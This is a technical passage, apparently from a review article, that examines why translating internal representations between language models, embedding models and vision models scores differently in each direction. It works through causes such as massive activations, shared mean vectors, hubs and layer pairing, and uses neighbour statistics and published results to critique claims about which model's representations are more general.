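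Counting how often each candidate is retrieved will reveal hubs. Adjusting distances for how crowded each neighbourhood is can improve accuracy. In the experiment with random vectors, one such adjustment raised the accuracy of translated queries from 13.8% to 47.6%.

### A few enormous coordinates

Some language models have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one coordinate averages about 2,557 and another about −1,507, while the median size is around 0.2. These massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Mistral-7B also has them on other punctuation and on some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

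The values barely depend on the text. Llama's performance hardly changed when Sun and colleagues fixed the values at their averages, but its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37% when they set the values to zero.

These large values can still dominate a translation score, because they occur on only some tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred, the first in each text, has a value of 2,500 in one coordinate, where the rest have 0, and each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.5. That coordinate then accounts for about 98% of the total variance, so a translator could score about 0.98 just by recognising first tokens. To score as well when translating into a model without such a coordinate, it would have to predict the content of the representations.

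Using one vector per text doesn't solve the problem. If you average over tokens, the first token's activation of 2,557 contributes about 256 to the average for a ten-token text and 128 for a twenty-token text, so the largest coordinate mostly reflects the text's length. If you use the last token's vector from Llama-2-7B, it will contain massive activations when a one-sentence prompt ends in a full stop, but generally won't if you remove the full stop.

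The largest activations vary widely in size among newer models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found massive activations, as Sun and colleagues define them, in 20 of 24 models. The largest values ranged from under 150 in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Instruction tuning affected the largest value less than model family did. In three pairs of base and tuned Qwen2.5 models, tuning left the largest value unchanged at the smallest size, raised it by 0.5% at the middle size and lowered it by 28% at the largest. These changes were mainly in the late layers. Large coordinates are therefore a more likely cause of gaps between families than between a base model and its tuned version, except near the output.

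Leaving out the first token removes only part of the problem, because *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports other fixed coordinates that are large on most tokens, even in a model whose biggest hidden value was only 38.5. The paper also reports no massive activations in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whereas Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version. Because such findings disagree, researchers should check the models and layers they use. They can see how much of a gap depends on the largest target coordinates by scoring each coordinate separately or by leaving those few out.

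### A shared mean vector

A coordinate with the same large value in every vector has no effect on explained variance, because centring removes it. It can still affect cosine similarity unless researchers subtract the mean first. Suppose every target vector has the same length and consists of a common mean μ plus a deviation at right angles to it. If μ accounts for a share s of the squared length, then a translator that returns μ for every input has a cosine similarity of √s with every target.

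Yang and Eshraghian reported scores of 0.758 and 0.375 after training. A constant guess would get the same scores if a common mean made up about 57% and 14% of the target's squared length, respectively. These percentages are calculated from the scores, not measured in Llama or Mistral.

The mean can cause the gap even when the translators capture some of the variation around it. If a translator gets the mean right and explains a share R² of that variation, its cosine is roughly √(s + (1 − s)R²), where s is the mean's share of the target's squared length. If R² is 0.14 in both directions, the translations are equally good, but the cosine is about 0.75 for a target with half its squared length in a common mean and about 0.37 for a target with no common mean.

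*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two statistics to measure how large the mean is. The first is the average cosine between randomly paired inputs, which is roughly s. The second is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which equals the constant guess's score if all the vectors are equally long.

The common mean is often large in real models, but its size varies between them. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared unrelated questions in ten models and found average cosines from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. By the square-root rule, a constant guess would score about 0.89 for Aya and 0.99 for Qwen.

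The constant-guess score also depends on the layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the representations of each vocabulary item. In GPT-2, the typical distance of these averages from their common centre was about 0.8 times the centre's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. Those distances imply constant-guess scores of about 0.78 and 0.96, though averaging makes the spread look smaller than it is for individual tokens. Massive activations can also contribute to the mean. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in models where these activations are strong, the mean vector concentrates on the coordinates where they occur.

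The control is to centre each model's states by subtracting their mean, calculated on the training texts, before taking cosines. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between the centres of state clusters in the small model Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can act at once, and they can partly cancel out, so a small gap doesn't rule them out either.

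| Cause of a gap | Control that exposes it | Does it say anything about generality? |
|---|---|---|
| The targets' variance lies in different directions | Whiten both models and refit | No. It shows which directions dominate each model |
| Containment | Whiten, match the dimensions and try flexible maps; the gap should survive | Possibly, if the extra content is useful for other tasks |
| A curved relation and a linear map | Fit a flexible map | No |
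| A narrow source or a bottleneck | Cut both models to the same number of directions, and report the ceiling | No |
| Shrinkage and hubs | Count how often each candidate comes up; translate the candidates instead | No |
| A few very large coordinates in the target | Leave out those coordinates, or score each one separately | No |
| A shared mean vector | Subtract the mean, and score a constant guess | No |

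## Neighbour statistics across many models

Several of the gaps described above come from the translator. A linear map can't follow a curve, a bottleneck discards directions, and least squares shrinks its translations. Researchers can avoid these problems without fitting a map by checking whether texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Huh and colleagues used neighbours for a different reason: CKA showed them only a very weak trend towards alignment. Their main neighbour score is symmetric, but two related statistics are directional.

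### Information Imbalance

The first comes from Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*. For each point, find its nearest neighbour in space A and look up that neighbour's rank in space B. The rank is 1 if it is also the nearest neighbour in B, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. With N points, the Information Imbalance is

Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of each point's nearest neighbour in A).

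If A is unrelated to B, the ranks are random and average N/2, so Δ is 1. If the nearest neighbours always agree, Δ is 2/N, which is close to zero for a large set. Lower values mean that A predicts B better.

For example, suppose four towns lie on an east–west road at kilometres 0, 2, 5 and 9, and a fifth lies 100 kilometres north of the road's 2.3-kilometre point. Let A hold each town's full position and B only its east–west position.

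| Town | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Km 0 | Km 2 | 1 | Km 2 | 1 |
| Km 2 | Km 0 | 2 | Northern town | 4 |
| Km 5 | Km 2 | 2 | Northern town | 4 |
| Km 9 | Km 5 | 1 | Km 5 | 1 |
| Northern town | Km 2 | 1 | Km 2 | 1 |

The average ranks are 1.4 and 2.2, so Δ(A→B) is 0.56 and Δ(B→A) is 0.88. The full position (A) predicts the east–west position (B) better than B predicts A, because A contains B.

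Glielmo and colleagues use the two values to distinguish four relations between spaces. Two spaces are equivalent if both values are near 0 and independent if both are near 1. They share some information if both values are in between, and one contains the other if one value is low and the other is high. The relation can be curved, since only the order of the neighbours matters.

The statistic still depends on which directions have the most variance. Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-dimensional cloud of points whose spread along z is a tenth of its spread along x and y. Distances computed without z are practically equivalent to distances computed with it. This can make one space appear to hold more information than another when both hold the same. If we copy a cloud that has equal spread in all three directions and shrink z to a tenth in the copy, a linear map still translates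 perfectly both ways. But z hardly affects which points are neighbours in the copy, so the copy behaves like a projection onto x and y, and the original seems to hold more information. Whitening both spaces would remove this difference.

A shared mean vector, another problem from the previous section, has no effect on straight-line distances, because shifting every point by the same amount leaves them unchanged. A few very large coordinates can still dominate the distances if their values differ between texts.

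### What the synthetic tests show

Acevedo and colleagues used a directed statistic, Information Imbalance, in tests on random vectors, and found that the originals predicted noisy, partly collapsed copies better than the copies predicted the originals. Noise alone would not have produced this gap. If you add equal noise to every coordinate of normally distributed vectors with equal variances, the originals and the copies become statistically interchangeable once you rescale them. But they also multiplied the vectors by random matrices, which collapse some directions completely and stretch the others unequally. Part of the gap therefore reflects lost information, and part comes from the unequal stretching, which has the same effect as shrinking z.

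Repeating the containment test with vectors of 100,000 components instead of 100 made the gap small. A small gap between two very high-dimensional representations is therefore weak evidence that they are equally informative.

### Five base models of equal width

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) compared OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All five are base models with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so neither instruction tuning nor width can explain differences between them. The inputs were 20-token excerpts, 50,000 each from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, code, books and papers. The last token's state represented each excerpt.

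They also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. To find twice as many neighbours, you have to go twice as far on a line and 1.4 times as far on a plane, but only 1.014 times as far in 50 dimensions. The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096, and peaked in the middle of each network, roughly between layers 7 and 20 in most of the models and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT.

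At these peaks, the models predicted one another's neighbours well. Pythia and OPT had the highest peaks, and their peak layers contained the other models' representations, as measured by Information Imbalance. Between Pythia and OPT, the values were very small and closer to equal in both directions. Cheng and colleagues plot these results and mark the layer pairs with values below 0.1, but do not give the size of the gaps.

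This counts against the idea that the better model is the better source. Pythia and OPT are much weaker than Llama-3 and Mistral on standard benchmarks, and they were trained on far less text than Llama-3. Cheng and colleagues found that a higher peak tended to go with better next-token prediction, but the correlation was weak (−0.46 between dimension and prediction error, p = 0.09) and mixed differences between models with differences between texts. For example, every model had a lower dimension on the novels, which were also the least typical of the training data. The correlation is therefore little evidence of whether Pythia is a better model than Llama-3.

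A representation could still be more general without making the model more accurate. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence that the high dimension reflects useful content. The high dimension mostly disappeared when they shuffled the words, and in Pythia it grew during training. Simple classifiers trained on the layers where the dimension peaks did well at spotting ungrammatical or incoherent sentences, and those layers were also the first to work well for detecting toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. But these tests compare layers within each model, so they don't establish that the extra content in Pythia's representations, compared with Llama-3's, is useful.

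The training data could also explain the pattern. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which supplied a third of the test excerpts, and OPT's training data overlaps with the Pile's. Familiarity with the test texts might have given both models more detailed representations, and training on similar data might have made them similar to each other. Repeating the comparison on text written after all five models were trained would test this.

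### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B

Acevedo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion. Both models read the same English sentences from novels, and each representation was an average over the last 20 tokens. From a little after the first layers until about halfway through the networks, the two models' representations predicted each other equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's representations predicted Llama's far better than the reverse. They call the gap "massive" but show it only as a pair of curves, without printed values.

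They don't state whether the models were base or instruction-tuned. DeepSeek calls its tuned model DeepSeek-V3 and its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, while Llama-3-8B is the name of a base model. If they used the names strictly, the tuned model was the better source, which is the opposite of what Yang and Eshraghian's explanation predicts. But the models also differ in size, width, developer and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning or size.

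The direction of the gap also depends on which layers researchers pair. Within each model, late layers predicted early layers better than the reverse, and this effect could outweigh the difference between the models. Llama's last layer predicted the first half of DeepSeek-V3's layers better than they predicted it, but the direction reversed for the second half. Researchers who pair a late layer of one model with an early layer of the other could therefore get a gap in either direction, depending on which model supplies the late layer.

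A gap between the two directions can appear even within one model. Acevedo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 English sentences and their translations into five other languages. In the last quarter of the network, the English representations predicted those of the other languages better than the other way around. Both directions worked about equally well near the middle, and in the first few layers the other languages were slightly better predictors. The same weights produced both sets of vectors, so differences in the inputs alone can create a gap. English is probably the better source in the later layers because it dominates the training data, but Acevedo and colleagues did not test this directly.

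### Cycle-kNN

The second statistic, cycle-kNN(X→Y), is the share of texts for which a round trip between spaces X and Y returns to the starting text. The trip goes from a text to its k nearest neighbours in Y, then to the k nearest neighbours of each of those texts in X. It succeeds if the original text is among the neighbours found in X.

A higher Cycle-kNN score is better, whereas a lower Information Imbalance (Δ) is better. The two measures also use arrows in opposite directions. Cycle-kNN(X→Y) starts from neighbours in Y, so its closest counterpart is Δ(Y→X).

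Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, give an example with six texts, each represented by one number per space, and k = 2:

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 26 | 49 | 60 | 87 | 90 |
| Y | 34 | 56 | 58 | 57 | 63 | 37 |

Text 1's nearest neighbours in Y are texts 6 and 2. Text 2's nearest neighbours in X are texts 1 and 3, so text 1 succeeds. Text 6 fails because neither of its nearest neighbours in Y has text 6 as a nearest neighbour in X. Five of the six texts succeed for X→Y, but only three for Y→X.

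Both scores are based on the same matched pairs of texts. A trip from text i through text j succeeds if j is near i in Y and i is near j in X. The same two conditions let a trip in the other direction start at j and return through i. The example has six such pairs. Five different texts appear as i, but only texts 2, 3 and 4 appear as j, so the scores are 5/6 and 3/6.

Those three texts are hubs. They sit close together in the middle of Y and take up 10 of the 12 places on its neighbour lists. A text that appears on no list in Y can't be the neighbour in a matched pair, so it lowers the Y→X score. A higher score for X→Y can therefore mean that Y has more hubs, and more texts that appear on no list, without Y being more informative. In the example, each text has its own number in each space, so either number identifies the text exactly.

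### Is language what other representations converge on?

Zhang and colleagues computed cycle-kNN for 58 models: 29 language models, 22 vision models and 7 models of point clouds, which are sets of points that trace the shape of a 3D object. They used 1,024 images with captions for the comparison of vision and language, and 1,024 objects for the comparisons with point clouds. With k = 10, the average scores were:

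| Comparison | Score | Score with the order reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → language | 0.577 | 0.566 | 0.010 |
| Point clouds → language | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.030 |
| Point clouds → vision | 0.720 | 0.674 | 0.046 |

The gap between vision and language was positive in 530 of 638 model pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that representations of every kind converge on the structure of language as models become more powerful. This claim goes further than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which language has no special role.

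An independent study by Acevedo and colleagues gives some support for the direction of the gap between vision and language. It compared DeepSeek-V3's representations of captions with the vision model DINOv2's representations of the matching images. The lowest Information Imbalance was about 0.10 from text to images and 0.30 from images to text, so starting from language neighbours worked better here too. But the study joined five captions for each image, which may have given the language model unusually complete descriptions, and DeepSeek-V3 is more than two thousand times as large as DINOv2.

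The gap in Zhang and colleagues' data is tiny, since a difference of 0.010 means about ten more of the 1,024 items completed the round trip. The 638 pairs are also much weaker evidence than 638 separate experiments, because they reuse the same 51 models, images and captions. A peculiarity of the captions could skew most of the pairs in the same direction.

Each direction's score also comes from its own best pair of layers, so the gap may compare different layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that choosing the best of many layer pairs raises the score even for unrelated representations. Layer selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Zhang and colleagues report that it appears across the full grid of layers in the examples they plot.

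One of Zhang and colleagues' checks contradicts their own proof. They prove in an appendix that the two scores must be equal when k = 1, because each text can be the start of only one matched pair and the end of only one. But in another appendix they report a statistically significant gap at k = 1 in all three comparisons. Ties between equally distant neighbours could break the proof, but they don't mention any. If there were no ties, there must be an error in the calculation.

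Even a reliable gap would not show convergence on language, because convergence is a change over time or with scale. Zhang and colleagues measured finished models and did not follow any through training. The gap also did not grow with model size. It was about as large for a vision model with 5.7 million weights as for one with 7 billion. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it does not support a claim about where models end up as they become more powerful. To show that vision models move towards language, they would need evidence that similarity rises mainly because the vision models change.

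The point-cloud results fit the claim poorly too. The gap was larger when point clouds were paired with vision than with language. A directional version of CKA agreed with cycle-kNN on vision and language but gave the opposite direction for point clouds and vision. Zhang and colleagues caution that this measure is sensitive to differences in width, so the disagreement may reflect the measure more than the models.

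As further evidence, they note that language models resemble one another more than vision models do, with an average CKA of 0.904 against 0.857. But all 29 language models learned by predicting text, while the vision models used several different training methods. That could explain the difference without any pull towards language.

Finally, a set of 1,024 items can reveal only coarse similarities. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common. It was 13.5% with 1,024 candidates but 0.8% with 15 million. In a small set, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles. In a larger set, the vision model's neighbours are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found no comparable drop between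 two models of the same kind. They used a symmetric score, so their result doesn't refute the directional gap, but nobody knows whether a gap of 0.010 would persist in a larger set.

### Density and dimension

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to density. They measure density by the average distance between points after scaling every vector to length 1, and find that language representations are among the most compact. To test the idea, they generated eight kinds of artificial data, with 1,000 points in each space, and made one space up to five times as spread out as the other. The gap grew with the difference in spread for all eight kinds, and they conclude that a difference in density is enough to produce a gap.

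But they spread the points out by adding noise, which also blurs the groups that the two spaces share, so the test doesn't separate the effect of density from that of lost information. A uniform difference in density can't produce a gap, because multiplying every distance by five leaves every neighbour list unchanged. Uneven density can produce one, as the crowded middle of Y does in the six-text example, but the average distance doesn't measure unevenness.

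For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance is 2 minus twice the average cosine, so compactness in this sense mostly measures the shared mean vector. Qwen3-30B-A3B's average cosine of 0.98, given earlier, corresponds to a typical distance of 0.2, and Aya-Expanse-8B's 0.79 corresponds to 0.65. The neighbour order depends mostly on how the vectors vary around their mean, which neither number measures.

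Intrinsic dimension describes that variation, and the two studies disagree about its role. Zhang and colleagues argue that language is the best source because training has compressed its representations most. Cheng and colleagues found that the best sources were the representations that varied in the most independent directions. These explanations conflict, although the measurements don't strictly do so, because vectors can cluster tightly around a large mean and still vary in many directions. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier research is also divided, with some studies linking high dimension to learning new categories from a few examples and others linking low dimension to robustness against noise.

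Zhang and colleagues' explanation also leads to a wrong prediction. They expect the gap to grow with the difference in density, and they rank language as the most compact, then vision, then point clouds. The gap between point clouds and language should therefore be the largest, but the gap between point clouds and vision was about 50% larger.

Neither study measured the property identified as important in the other. Measuring intrinsic dimension, average distance and the number of hubs in the same models, before and after whitening, would show which property predicts the direction of the gap.

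## Fitted maps across many pairs of models

Yang and Eshraghian's two-to-one ratio came from fitted translators, which have faults that neighbour statistics avoid. To judge whether that ratio is unusual, you need to know how much the two directions differ for other pairs of models. A few researchers have made this comparison possible by fitting maps in both directions for every pair in a group of models.

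### Five base models and a shared space

Four of the five base models that Gabriel and colleagues compared are transformers. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier tokens. At the final layer, their free linear maps found the right text between 70% and 97% of the time, depending on the pair and the direction. The largest gap between the two directions of a pair was 16 percentage points. Each score comes from only 160 test texts. With so few, the scores of two equally good directions would differ by chance by about three points on average and rarely by more than ten, so the 16-point gap is probably real. Instruction tuning can't have caused it, because none of the five models was instruction-tuned.

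They built their shared space, where the largest gap was only 6 points, with Generalized Procrustes Analysis, a method that rotates several sets of points to bring them as close as possible to their common average. It works as follows:

1. Subtract each model's average vector and keep only its 100 highest-variance directions. Every model now has a table with one row per training text and 100 columns.
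2. Use the first model's table as a draft of the shared space.
3. Rotate each model's table to bring it as close as possible to the draft.
4. Replace the draft with the average of the five rotated tables.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the total distance stops falling.

The method minimises the sum of ‖XₘRₘ − G‖² over all models, where Xₘ is model m's table, Rₘ is its rotation and G is the shared table. Step 3 has an exact solution. Any matrix is a rotation, followed by a stretch, followed by another rotation, so XₘᵀG can be written as UΣWᵀ, where Σ is the stretch. Leaving out the stretch gives the best rotation, Rₘ = UWᵀ. The first model's table is only a starting point, so that model has no special status in the result.

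### Why rotations leave little room for a gap

To translate a text from one of the models, A, to another, B, you find the rotated B vector nearest to the text's rotated A vector. To translate from B to A, you start with the text's rotated B vector and search among A's. Both searches use the same table of cosine similarities, with a row for each of A's vectors and a column for each of B's. The nearest vector is the one with the highest value in the text's row when translating from A to B, or in its column when translating from B to A. Because both directions share this table, the average cosine between matching vectors is exactly the same both ways. With free maps, each direction has its own weights and its own table.

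Retrieval accuracy can still differ between the two directions. Suppose A's vector for text 1 has cosines of 0.7 and 0.6 with B's vectors for texts 1 and 2, and A's vector for text 2 has cosines of 0.8 and 0.9 with the same two vectors. Each of A's vectors is closest to B's vector for the same text, so A to B scores 100%. But B's vector for text 1 is closer to A's vector for text 2 (0.8) than to A's vector for text 1 (0.7), so B to A scores only 50%.

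Chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points somewhere among this many pairs, so the shared-space results are compatible with no gap. They don't show that the five models are equally informative, because rotations could hardly have revealed a difference.

For free maps, 128 training texts are too few to determine the weights, so a standard solver returns the smallest-weight map that fits them. That map translates any new text into a mixture of the 128 training targets, in proportions that depend only on the source model's vectors. The 16-point gap may therefore partly reflect how well each model's vectors support guessing from a few examples. Fitting the maps on thousands of texts would show how much of the gap remains.

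The same limit affected the shared space. After centring, 128 texts vary in at most 127 directions, so keeping more than that adds nothing. Gabriel and colleagues saw accuracy level off as they kept more directions. They traced this to the sample size, after initially taking it for a property of the models.

The choice of method also changed which models looked similar. When nearest neighbours were compared without fitting any map, the four pairs that included Mamba agreed least. But the best of the 20 free maps, which scored 0.97, connected Mamba with the transformer SmolLM2. In the shared space, Mamba and Qwen were the weakest pair, with scores below 0.80 in both directions on the first set of texts.

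### Seven instruction-tuned models

Sudakov and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models. They trained their translators on prompts from LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 instruction-following conversations, and tested them on 300 other prompts. Each translator converts the states of all the source model's layers into those of all the target model's layers, and learns which layers to combine.

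For each target layer, the translator learns a vector called a query. From each source layer's state, it computes a vector called a key. The dot product of a query and a key scores how useful that source layer is for that target layer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 for each target layer:

α = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where Q holds the queries, K holds the keys and d is their length. For a 36-layer source and a 16-layer target, α is a table with 16 rows and 36 columns. The translator averages the source layers with these weights. It then converts each average into the target's space with a matrix and a small neural network, which are the same for every layer. The keys depend on the prompt, so the weights do too.

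As a comparison, Sudakov and colleagues paired layers at the same relative depth and kept the rest of the translator the same. They sorted the pairs of models into "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger" by number of layers, not parameters, so Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, counts as bigger than Llama-3.1-8B, with 32.

| Score | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1, learned layer map | 0.847 | 0.808 |
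| Precision@1, learned layer map | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Next-token overlap, learned layer map | 0.422 | 0.449 |
| Recall@1, fixed layer pairs | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Precision@1, fixed layer pairs | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Next-token overlap, fixed layer pairs | 0.411 | 0.435 |

Next-token overlap measures how far the translated state and the target's own state agree on the five likeliest next tokens. (The paper's appendix defines it differently, as agreement about which texts are neighbours after converting states into token predictions.)

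With the learned layer map, the better direction depends on the score. Deeper sources score about four points higher on recall, while shallower sources score nearly three points higher on next-token overlap. On precision, the two directions effectively tie, with a difference of 0.004. Hubs are one reason recall and precision can give different results.

The table also shows that fixed layer pairs create part of the gap. Learning the layer map cuts the recall gap from seven points to four and removes a precision gap of six points. When a 16-layer model is the source and a 36-layer model is the target, fixed pairing assigns each source layer to two or three target layers. The translator then returns the same vector for those target layers, apart from an overall scale and shift, although their real states differ. In the other direction, fixed pairing just leaves 20 of the source's layers unused.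 A shallow source is therefore at a disadvantage even if its states contain all the information needed.

### Which pairs have the largest gaps

Sudakov and colleagues also give scores for individual pairs of models. With fixed layer pairs, recall in the two directions differs by 1 to 20 points, with a median of 6.5. The smallest differences mean little, because with 300 test prompts, differences of about three points would arise by chance. The largest difference is between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, where recall was 0.793 from Qwen to Llama and 0.591 from Llama to Qwen.

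The five largest gaps all involve Llama-3.2-1B, which is the better target in all six of its pairs. It is also by far the shallowest model, so we would expect this from the problem with fixed pairing. Excluding Llama-3.2-1B reduces the average advantage of deeper sources from seven points to four.

Model family doesn't explain the gaps, which average 8 points within the Llama and Qwen families and 7 points between families. The number of parameters initially seems a better explanation, because translation worked better from the larger model to the smaller one in 17 of the 20 pairs whose names give different sizes. This pattern alone doesn't show that larger models have more general representations.

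But the pattern reversed when Sudakov and colleagues used a plain neural network that takes all the source layers at once and predicts all the target layers. The better direction changed in 16 of the 21 pairs, and the larger model was the better source in only 4 of the 20. The table below gives each model's average Recall@1 over its six partners.

| Model | Layers | As source, fixed layer pairs | As target, fixed layer pairs | As source, plain network |
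|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the best source with one translator but the worst with the plain network, probably because the plain network overfits. The model's 32 layers of 4,096 numbers give the network 131,072 inputs, so the network's first step alone has about 1.3 billion weights to learn from roughly 1,000 prompts. With Llama-3.2-1B as the source, that step has a quarter as many. The plain network is a worse translator overall, so its results are a poor guide to which model is more informative, but they show that a consistent pattern across 20 pairs can come from the translator.

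Next-token overlap depends mostly on the target. With fixed layer pairs, the six largest gaps between directions are in the six pairs that include Gemma-2-2B, which scored between 0.27 and 0.30 as a target and between 0.40 and 0.46 as a source. This also explains the apparent advantage of shallower sources. Gemma has fewer layers than every other model except Llama-3.2-1B, so five of the six translations into Gemma fall into the deeper-to-shallower group and lower that group's average. Without Gemma's pairs, the deeper-to-shallower average rises from 0.411 to 0.46 and the shallower-to-deeper average rises from 0.435 to 0.45, which puts deeper sources slightly ahead.

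Mean squared error would be even more misleading. The learned translator's error was between 7.4 and 7.9 when Gemma was the target but around 0.1 when a Llama model was. Sudakov and colleagues normalised the states for training but report errors on the original scale, where Gemma's values are much larger.

### Translating embeddings without paired texts

Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search, provide another set of gaps. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between such models without running the same text through both. Their method, vec2vec, converts each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to produce vectors they misclassify. It is also trained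 to return a vector to its starting point after a round trip and to preserve the similarities between texts.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced this with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches clusters across models by how similar each one is to the other clusters in its own model. It fits a rotation to the resulting rough pairs of texts, then refines it by repeatedly translating vectors and matching them with their nearest neighbours. A run takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU.

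Both methods cover the same ten pairs of embedding models in both directions. The table below shows five pairs. The last column shows a baseline in which Jha and colleagues tried to match the two sets of vectors using only the distances within each set, then averaged the matched target vectors.

| A and B | vec2vec, right text first: A→B / B→A | vec2vec, cosine: A→B / B→A | mini-vec2vec, cosine: A→B / B→A | Baseline, cosine: A→B / B→A |
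|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite and GTE | 95% / 95% | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.69 |
| GTR and GTE | 93% / 91% | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.70 |
| GTR and E5 | 84% / 82% | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.70 |
| Granite and E5 | 98% / 99% | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| Granite and GTR | 99% / 99% | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

The vec2vec translators found the right text among 8,192 candidates almost equally often in both directions, but their cosines differ by up to 0.12 between the two directions. The baseline's cosines differ by even more, although it almost never found the right text for these pairs. It scored 0.85 into GTE and 0.70 into GTR without translating anything, probably because its output was close to the target's average vector. The cosine gaps therefore reflect the target more than the translation.

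Dar estimates that the mean vector accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of the length of these models' vectors, and subtracts it before fitting. Across all ten pairs, the two directions then differ by at most 0.03 in cosine and two percentage points in retrieval. Subtracting the mean doesn't fully explain these small differences, because maps close to rotations would have kept the cosine gaps small anyway.

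Cosine and retrieval can even favour opposite directions. Jha and colleagues also translated between GTE and Qwen, a much larger embedding model with 4 billion weights. The cosine was 0.84 from Qwen to GTE and 0.50 in the other direction. But the right text ranked first among 1,024 candidates 88% of the time from Qwen to GTE and 92% of the time in the other direction.

The disagreement is larger for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Translation from CLIP to Granite found the right text 72% of the time, compared with 35% from Granite to CLIP, although cosine similarity was slightly higher when translating into CLIP (0.78 against 0.74). CLIP has 512 dimensions and Granite has 768, so the narrower model was the better source here.

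The gap can also depend on the test texts. On questions and Wikipedia answers like those used in training, vec2vec found the right text 99% of the time from GTR to Stella and 100% of the time from Stella to GTR. On medical records, the same translators scored 27% from GTR to Stella and 56% from Stella to GTR. Translating from GTR to E5 worked slightly better than the reverse on the familiar texts (84% against 82%) but much worse on tweets (53% against 80%).

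Some of these differences may be due to luck in training. Only three of 15 test runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy within the allotted training time. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results. Repeated runs of Dar's method, by contrast, gave almost identical scores.

### How unusual is a two-to-one gap?

In most of these experiments, the better direction scores well under twice as high as the worse one. With fixed layer pairs, the largest ratio between recall scores in the 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models is 1.3. For the ten pairs of embedding models that both methods cover, the largest ratio between vec2vec's cosines is under 1.2. Ratios near two occur mostly where at least one direction works badly. The ratio reached 1.8 with the plain neural network for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.1 for retrieval between Granite and CLIP.

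Yang and Eshraghian measured their gap with cosine similarity, so the nearest comparison is the ratio of 1.7 between Qwen and GTE. For that pair, retrieval was slightly better in the direction with the lower cosine, and the baseline's cosines had an even larger ratio, 0.85 to 0.38. Yang and Eshraghian's gap is therefore large but not unprecedented, and a similar gap can arise even when the direction with the higher cosine is no better at identifying texts.

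It also can't show that instruction tuning is the cause. The 16-point retrieval gap came from a group of base models and the 20-point gap from a group of instruction-tuned models. A gap between a base model and a tuned one could be evidence about tuning only if it exceeded the gaps found between two base models or two tuned ones with the same translator, score and texts.

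## Tests of whether the target model can use the translated states

Explained variance, cosine similarity and retrieval accuracy measure how close a translated vector is to the target model's own vector, but not whether the target model can use the translated one. Stitching tests this by running the target's remaining layers on the translated vector. The direction that does better in stitching is not always the one with the better vector scores.

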